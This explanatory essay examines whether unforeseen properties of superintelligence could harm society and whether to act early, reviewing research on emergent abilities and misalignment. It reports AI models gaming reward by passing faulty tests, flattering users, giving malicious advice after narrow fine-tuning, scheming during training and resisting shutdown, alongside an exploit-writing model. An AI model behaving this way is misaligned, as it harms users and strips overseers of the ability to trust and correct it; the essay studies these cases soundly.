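# Unforeseen properties of superintelligence: whether they could harm society, and whether to act before they are known

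## What is being argued about?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build one, but nobody has yet, so it may have properties that nobody has predicted. People have argued for more than a decade about whether such properties could harm society, and whether to take precautions now or wait until the properties are better understood. They often use the same words to mean different things.

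The meaning of "superintelligence" has stayed fairly steady. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) has almost the same definition. The essay *Keep the Future Human* uses "full" artificial general intelligence for a system that matches or beats top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. These definitions specify little besides what the system can do. Bostrom noted that his leaves open how the system would work internally. Most of the potential for unforeseen properties lies in other questions the definitions leave open, such as what the system would aim at, how many copies would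 run and how far people would come to depend on it.

The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's argument, humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not make chimpanzees any safer from humans.

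As of December 2026, no AI system meets the definition, because none outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The abilities of current systems are also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, covers evidence up to December 2025. By then, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The same systems still failed at some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. AI has advanced quickly since December 2025.

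### Three ways to be surprised

An unforeseen property is a capability, tendency or social effect of a system that people failed to predict in kind, timing or extent.

Chlorofluorocarbons, once common as coolants, are an example of surprise in kind. People thought they were benign until Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the stratosphere. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, lists this among several cases in which the harm came through a previously unknown mechanism. The board game Go is an example of surprise in timing. Programmers had long expected a machine to master it, but many thought this was still about a decade away when Google's program AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016. Fuel economy is an example of surprise in extent. Drivers whose cars burn less fuel per mile drive more miles, which cancels up to a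 third of the saving. A planner who counted on the full saving would correctly predict that fuel use would fall but overestimate by how much.

People can already describe much of what they fear from superintelligence, but they can't foresee its timing or extent. For example, the economists whom Bengio and colleagues cite disagree about how large job losses will be. Alan Turing already wondered whether people could keep a thinking machine subservient by turning off the power. Harm of a kind that nobody has described is harder to argue about, because neither side can give an example of it.

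### Four meanings of waiting

"Wait until more is known" can be advice about building superintelligence, regulating it, researching its safety, or preparing institutions such as courts, welfare systems and government agencies for its effects. A person can accept the advice for one of these and reject it for another.

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to October 22, 2025, want to prohibit building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Waiting to build in this way would require governments to legislate at once. People who want to wait to regulate usually want development to continue in the meantime.

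*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) argues against waiting in one case, the possibility that AI systems become sentient, because a country that waits for proof will start too late to build its capacity to govern such systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the problems one by one. In an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems speed up AI research, some dangers would come before AI is good enough to help with them. A group might use AI of middling ability to seize a country or an AI company. It would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask that superintelligence to restore the balance. Society could deliberately postpone other problems. For instance, governments might agree that nobody may send space-settling probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to consider the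 question with a superintelligence's help.

The four decisions affect one another. Slower building leaves more time for the other three, so someone who would hold back construction can wait somewhat longer on research and rules. Anyone who wants to build at full speed and put off everything else is counting on the remaining time being enough.

### Mars, an asteroid and a message from space

The best-known exchange on the subject shows how easily people shift between the meanings. It began in November 2013, when Russell asked an audience at a south London art gallery to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. There would be pandemonium, he said, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. He made a version of the comparison in a 2014 article in The Independent, written with the physicists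 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) made famous a version in which the aliens send an email and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made a mild case for postponing safety research in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said such an AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on the problem productively. A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to sit on one. He expected AI to replace jobs within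 a couple of years and did not want to wait for institutions to act. He suggested a basic income or, failing that, paying people to study.

Rachel Lomasky, who works on AI, argued in Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* (2018) that it was "far too soon" to form policy on AI. She called government planning for general AI a "fool's errand" because nobody could yet tell what such systems would be like, let alone what consequences they would have. She wanted regulators to stay away and society to watch how AI affected it before making plans to control it. She added that this did not mean she wanted to hold up scientific progress. Ng and Lomasky both appear to favor waiting, but they disagreed about whether governments should prepare, though Ng was considering nearer and more familiar effects.

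In 2019 Russell answered Ng directly with an argument about lead time, which is how long a precaution takes to become effective once people decide on it. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. If a problem arrives in *T* years and the solution takes *L* years, work has to begin within *T* − *L* years, so a large *T* gives little reassurance when nobody knows *L*. Russell also thought the Mars comparison misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments were putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe on arrival. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, similarly argued that distance alone is no reason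 to ignore a catastrophe. It was responding to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

*Human Compatible* quotes a remark by the blogger Scott Alexander that sceptics and believers held the same position: a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems, and nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. This is partly right, since Ng was refusing to do the research himself and Russell was asking that somebody do it. But the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in his Overcoming Bias review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that Russell also wanted the whole field to stop building machines that optimise a fixed objective, which is much more than asking for a few researchers. Hanson thought the case for so large a change was far too weak. He compared Russell's warning to a warning about nuclear weapons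 in the year 1500, and thought the best course in such cases is usually to "collect general resources and wait". This does not refute the subtraction in Russell's argument. Hanson denied that work done so early would make *L* any shorter, and clearer definitions will not settle that disagreement.

The sceptics' dates have held up worse than their other reasons. Lomasky dismissed the therapy apps of 2018 as little more than toys, but AI companion apps now have tens of millions of users, according to Bengio and colleagues. Hanson expected people to know much more a decade before such systems arrived. The companies that want to build superintelligence now speak of the coming decade, and if they are anywhere near right, his own advice supports concrete work today. Lomasky's doubt that anyone can plan for something whose form is unknown does not depend on dates, and it still needs an answer. As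 for the email, Henshall reported in *Time* in 2023 that Russell thought the mood had changed, and that "humanity returned to the office", after more than 30,000 people signed an open letter that March calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Lomasky's doubt and Russell's urgency correspond to the two halves of an older problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can still steer a young technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The effects are hard to foresee because they depend on the products people make from the technology, the scale of use and the habits that grow up around it. Control is later lost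 because firms and users have built their business or their lives on the technology and resist any change.

Writers on AI still start from this dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, relies on it in discussing when to act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes it worse, because developers keep deploying systems in critical infrastructure, where harm may show only after it is done. The dilemma by itself favours neither side. *The Sentience Readiness Index* concludes from it that governments should build capacity now, while an opponent of early regulation can cite its point that a technology's effects are hard to know early on. Collingridge himself did not think the problem hopeless. His remedies included keeping several technical options open, making a technology's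 performance less sensitive to error and managing how far it becomes entrenched, so that people could correct a mistaken decision later. Genus and Stirling complain that the many people who cite him neglect these remedies. (The theory of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, treats the same idea formally.) *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two other ways out, flexible rules that follow new knowledge and early attempts to predict several possible futures. Prediction is of little use against a kind of property nobody has foreseen, and flexible rules help only if somebody notices the property in time.

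The dilemma is much more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of fairly successful environmental and safety regulation, much of it possible because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing known pollutants. Control has been hardest where the mechanism of harm was new, where the risk depended on how people reacted to the technology, or where the technology was so loosely defined that rules covered too much or too little. The article puts AI in the last group, and a superintelligence with unforeseen properties could well belong to all three. Maas would address the problem of definition by regulating what AI systems can do, since most AI techniques have both good and bad uses.

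Control is easier while there are few developers to watch, and there are few because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That could change once one of them publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because nobody can then recall them. Russell, however, claims that a superintelligence pursuing some objective would foresee and prevent an attempt to switch it off. Collingridge thought late control would be expensive, but if Russell is right, it might be impossible.

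### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related difficulty they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks. Their report does not recommend a policy.

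In Collingridge's account, waiting brings knowledge because the technology matures while people study it. But AI systems keep changing, so even a careful result may concern systems that developers have already replaced. Early rules have the same problem. Some governments base their requirements on the computing power used to train a model, but developers have since found large gains by letting models use more computing power while they answer, which such a threshold does not measure.

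Waiting does not guarantee more evidence. Models can now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes safety test results harder to trust, and developers often keep their training data and internal test results private. Competition would also remain a problem after the evidence was in, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Some early measures, though, are meant to produce evidence, including safety evaluations, compulsory disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures.

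## Have AI systems shown properties that their makers did not foresee?

Developers have several times found unexpected abilities or tendencies in their AI systems. The best-documented cases involve large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers still disagree about how foreseeable some of these cases were, and the oldest disagreement is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

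### Abilities that appear suddenly

As developers add parameters (a model's weights), training text and computing power, a language model's average error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve, which researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that performance on particular tasks often does not follow a smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, because nobody could then predict it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion.

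Wei and colleagues also describe a wrong guess by developers who knew their system well. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training method, and suggested trying a different architecture. Google later scored clearly above chance without that change, by scaling up to a model of 540 billion parameters, PaLM.

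Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. They assume that the error per token falls smoothly, as a power of the number of parameters *N*. The probability of getting one token right is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is positive and α is negative, and it climbs gradually towards 1 as *N* grows. If a task takes *L* independent steps and an answer gets credit only when every step is right, the probability of getting credit is *p*^*L*.

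If a problem takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time, and at 98%, it does so 82% of the time. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly. If the examiner counts wrong steps instead, the average falls from 3 to 1 to 0.2, which looks like ordinary progress. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 3% success rate will more often than not score zero on twenty questions.

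Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how ability is measured. When they counted wrong digits, performance improved smoothly, and when they used many more questions, even the small models scored better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed jumps. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

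Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this was an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. When they scored LaMDA on the probability itself, its jumps on those questions disappeared. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that this did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

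Steady improvement at the individual steps of a task is reassuring for safety only if someone is measuring it. A ten-step attack succeeds only if all ten steps work, and a model's success at this can go from almost never to usually within a generation or two of models. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that steady improvement can produce such a sudden change, but predicting it requires knowing what the steps are and how quickly the model is improving at them.

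### Predicting what a larger model can do

Later work has improved predictions, but they are still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped, or was too noisy to show a usable trend. The trends also depended on details of the set-up. Two research groups had ten tasks in common and found different trends on at least three of them.

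Giving small models extra training on a task can provide an earlier signal of whether stronger models will be able to do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who used this training to make an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

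van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reached much further ahead by giving small models hints, such as part of a worked solution or a nudge from a stronger model at each word. Models that score near zero unaided then get some problems right, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted a single curve to model size and amount of help together, then read off what a large model would score with no help at all. In one family of models, they used only those trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power. They predicted the largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points, whereas the standard method was 13 points too low. Across all the models and tests they tried, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

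*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting when an ability will appear during a single training run. Its forecasting system gave no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers designed so that the ability could not appear.

All these methods require a test of the ability, and hinting usually requires worked solutions too. They can therefore reduce surprise about when an ability will arrive and how strong it will be, but they cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues thought that probably nobody knew all the tasks the models of 2022 could already perform.

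### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others connected with the nonprofit Truthful AI found the clearest example of an unexpected kind of behaviour while studying how much language models can report about themselves. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers collected 6,000 examples of a request for computer code followed by an answer with a security flaw that was not pointed out. They then fine-tuned several models on these examples, which means giving them further training on a small, specialised set of data. One was GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

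The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate its alignment, roughly how well it fitted human values, it answered 40 out of 100, which led them to test it further. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but some of its answers to harmless questions stated that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were clearly misaligned, and on a larger set, 5.9% were. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

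Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not arise in their controls, where they trained models on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. So flawed code alone was not enough to make a model malicious, and the apparent reason for writing it mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave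 better. Sometimes the pattern revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did. Further training on only about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In *Position*, a paper arguing that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the original experiment's, because the models and scoring differ. But some of what looks like learned malice may be a more general weakening of earlier safety training, which any odd data could cause. That explanation is less dramatic,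 but it would give developers more kinds of data to worry about.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is predictable. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the training data in the model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more malicious the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. This is a strong result, but it came after others had discovered the effect, and it predicts which questions will draw malicious answers once somebody knows that the data are bad. Developers would rather know before training whether an innocent-looking dataset will cause trouble. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) attempts this and reports that leading language models are not naturally good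 at it. As of November 2026, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagreed about why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely.

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, but the fault in Betley's model was different. The model still refused the napalm request, yet it gave malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. The misaligned models were experiments, so the direct harm was negligible.

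### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o sycophantic, in a product that 500 million people used each week. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

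OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but the automated ones did not measure sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, probably because it flattered them. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and released the update.

OpenAI already knew that flattery was a risk. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The company was surprised by the extent of the flattery. The general warning did not help because nobody had turned it into a test that could stop a release. OpenAI also admitted it was surprised by how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before.

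It is hard to say how much harm followed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger. Someone who really was ill could have received similar lines, but the example doesn't show how often that happened. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran the model on its own servers and had an older version ready. Restoring that version could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

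### Hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026. In tests, it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares it with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

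Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. But a developer can expect an ability without training for it, and people had long expected AI to become good at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute had been measuring AI systems' hacking abilities since 2023. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. OpenAI was also checking new models for dangerous hacking ability in 2025.

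The surprise was therefore in timing and extent. The research group Epoch AI gathered results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks to see whether the jump was real, and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine partial successes into a complete attack. Moderate gains at each step of a task multiply, which may explain much of the leap from 2 to 181. If so, the developers could perhaps have foreseen it by tracking the steps separately, although nobody has shown that this would have let them predict when it would happen.

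Anthropic limited the immediate harm by first giving the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. When it published its findings in April, fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found had been fully fixed. Withholding a model is also a much weaker remedy than withdrawing a bad update, because other developers could be expected to produce the same hacking ability without trying to. The ability came from the same general improvements that make a model useful.

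### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use AI agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study what testing models one at a time can miss. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

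When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

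Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. When Vaid planted none, 33% of team agents still cheated in the first round, but this depended largely on one sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 out of 68 cheated. Cheating also did not always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated after moving to a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

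This kind of behavior was already known, but its extent was a surprise. Researchers had been writing about reward hacking for a decade, and other studies in 2026 had already found it spreading between agents. Vaid expected accepted cheats to spread, because people also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. But a developer who had tested the model alone and seen a cheating rate of 7% would not have expected so much cheating. The experiments caused no outside harm, and warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted. When one cheater's code carried no label, a single warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

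Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, according to an investigation by the research institute METR that the Washington Examiner described in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had first believed that only one or two agents were responsible.

### From these systems to a superintelligence

The people who build an AI system do not always know what it will do, as the example of emergent misalignment shows. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would not surprise its makers because they designed it would have to explain why they would understand it better than today's developers understand much weaker systems.

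Striking cases can't be used to estimate how often to expect surprises, because researchers write papers about training runs that went strangely wrong and seldom about the hundreds that went as planned. Most of the surprising abilities that Wei and colleagues listed were useful, such as arithmetic and following instructions.

Most of the harmful properties also belonged to a type that somebody had already described. Even emergent misalignment was new mainly in its cause, since malicious machines are an old idea. This counts against the idea that superintelligence will mainly do harm in ways that are now unimaginable, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because almost any failure resembles some earlier warning in hindsight. OpenAI's experience with flattery also shows that a general warning may achieve little.

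The evidence is mixed on whether such surprises become more common or more serious as models improve. In Betley's experiments, GPT-4o misbehaved more often than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the still smaller GPT-4o mini hardly did unless the researchers asked for code. Evans took this as a sign that larger models might be more vulnerable, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Claude Opus 5.5 had a perfect record in Vaid's test, which suggests that a highly capable model can also be well behaved. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking of models may depend on the test.

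The remedies used in these cases are the hardest part to apply to a superintelligence. Researchers could retrain the misaligned models, OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview. In each case, people noticed the property while they still controlled the system. These three cases cannot show that anyone could correct a superintelligence that resisted correction, because none of the models could have stopped its developers. Whether smaller incidents would give enough warning about a superintelligence is a separate question.

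## Is ignorance of a superintelligence's properties a reason to expect harm?

The simplest argument for expecting harm is that a superintelligence would be far more capable than any human, so nobody can predict what it will do, and therefore nobody can rule out that it will do harm. Even if all of this is true, it does not show that harm is likely, just as being unable to rule out that a stranger on a train is a murderer does not show that he probably is one.

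### Predicting an abler mind

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) tried to prove that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He argued that a person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition no person is.

At most, this proves that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A weak chess player can guess a champion's move when only one move avoids checkmate, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. The proof also applies to harmless systems. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board,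 but knows that it will not knock over the board. The novice can be sure of this only because the program has no way to act outside the game, which is not true of an AI agent with internet access.

People can also predict where a capable agent will end up without predicting how it will get there. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot guess a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Similarly, he could predict that Garry Kasparov would beat a lesser grandmaster because he knew that Kasparov was trying to win.

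*Vingean uncertainty* compares the chess computer Deep Blue with a player that picks moves at random, with the same probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer is equally unsure of the next move in both cases. But a strange move by the random player is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything the observer had thought of. Surprises from a capable agent therefore tend to serve its goals, and whether they are good for anyone else depends on those goals.

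Knowing a superintelligence's main goal may not be enough to foresee harm. Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone alive tumours, because that is the quickest way to test treatments. Bostrom was more hopeful in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. He thought the builders of a superintelligence could influence its values, so people could predict much of the future by working out what the builders would want. This works only if the builders give the system the values they intend.

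Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, draws much stronger conclusions from unpredictability in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Citing a later paper by Yampolskiy, Hunt argues that nobody can control a superintelligence because nobody can predict it, and that the world should pause frontier development. But passengers who cannot predict a driver's turns can still choose a driver who wants to reach the airport. Yampolskiy concludes only that completely safe AI is impossible, and thinks people can still make AI safer.

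### The symmetry objection

Unknown properties might also be good. A superintelligence might cure diseases in ways nobody has thought of, or settle disputes that people have given up on. If an unknown property is as likely to help as to harm, the unknown benefits and harms cancel out, and society should decide based on what it knows.

The weak point is the phrase "as likely", which treats ignorance as knowledge that the odds are even. Bertrand's paradox shows why this is a mistake. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means. If it means picking two points on the edge and joining them, the chance is 1/3. If it means picking a point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to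 the radius, the chance is 1/2. If it means picking the line's midpoint anywhere in the circle, the chance is 1/4. Each method spreads the chances evenly, but over different things. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses the paradox mainly against people who are confident of doom, but it equally undermines the claim that unknown goods and harms are equally likely.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) describes a way to represent ignorance without turning it into even odds. For example, you might have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for only one star, so your degree of "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. The gap between these two numbers measures your ignorance. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, because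 one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

If you had seen none of the sides, a star and a blank would each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Complete ignorance about a superintelligence would likewise make both disaster and great benefit fully plausible, with no evidence for either. Showing that harm is more likely or matters more requires an additional fact or value judgement. People have argued from the range of possible goals, the usefulness of power, the design of existing institutions and the greater weight of losses.

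### Counting possible goals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) claims that such a system is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. A common argument for this is that only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so unless training strongly favours those goals, the system will probably end up with others.

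The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument is that more possible schemers than honest systems would score well in training, because a schemer could do so with almost any final goal, while an honest system would need fairly specific goals.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets all 992 examples right can give any of those sums for each of the other 99,999,008 pairs, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 such functions. Almost all of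 them are useless at addition, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen.

Some networks fit their training data but fail on new examples, so this success was not inevitable. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%. Training evidently does not select at random from all the networks that fit the data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

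Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others replied that the parody should have counted the possible settings of a network's weights, since those are what training adjusts. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, because the weights that a simple function does not need can take any value. Counting settings therefore correctly makes it likely that a network will learn to add. But many unwanted goals are simple too. A capable model that was scheming would also give correct answers in training, so its good performance on new sums would not reveal its goals.

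This reply answers the parody, but the argument then depends on which goals are simple for a real network, and nobody knows how to measure that. In the discussion below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author points out that hardly any of the sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution still produces legs because it does not select DNA at random. Counting possible goals is just as poor a guide to a superintelligence until someone describes how training selects among them.

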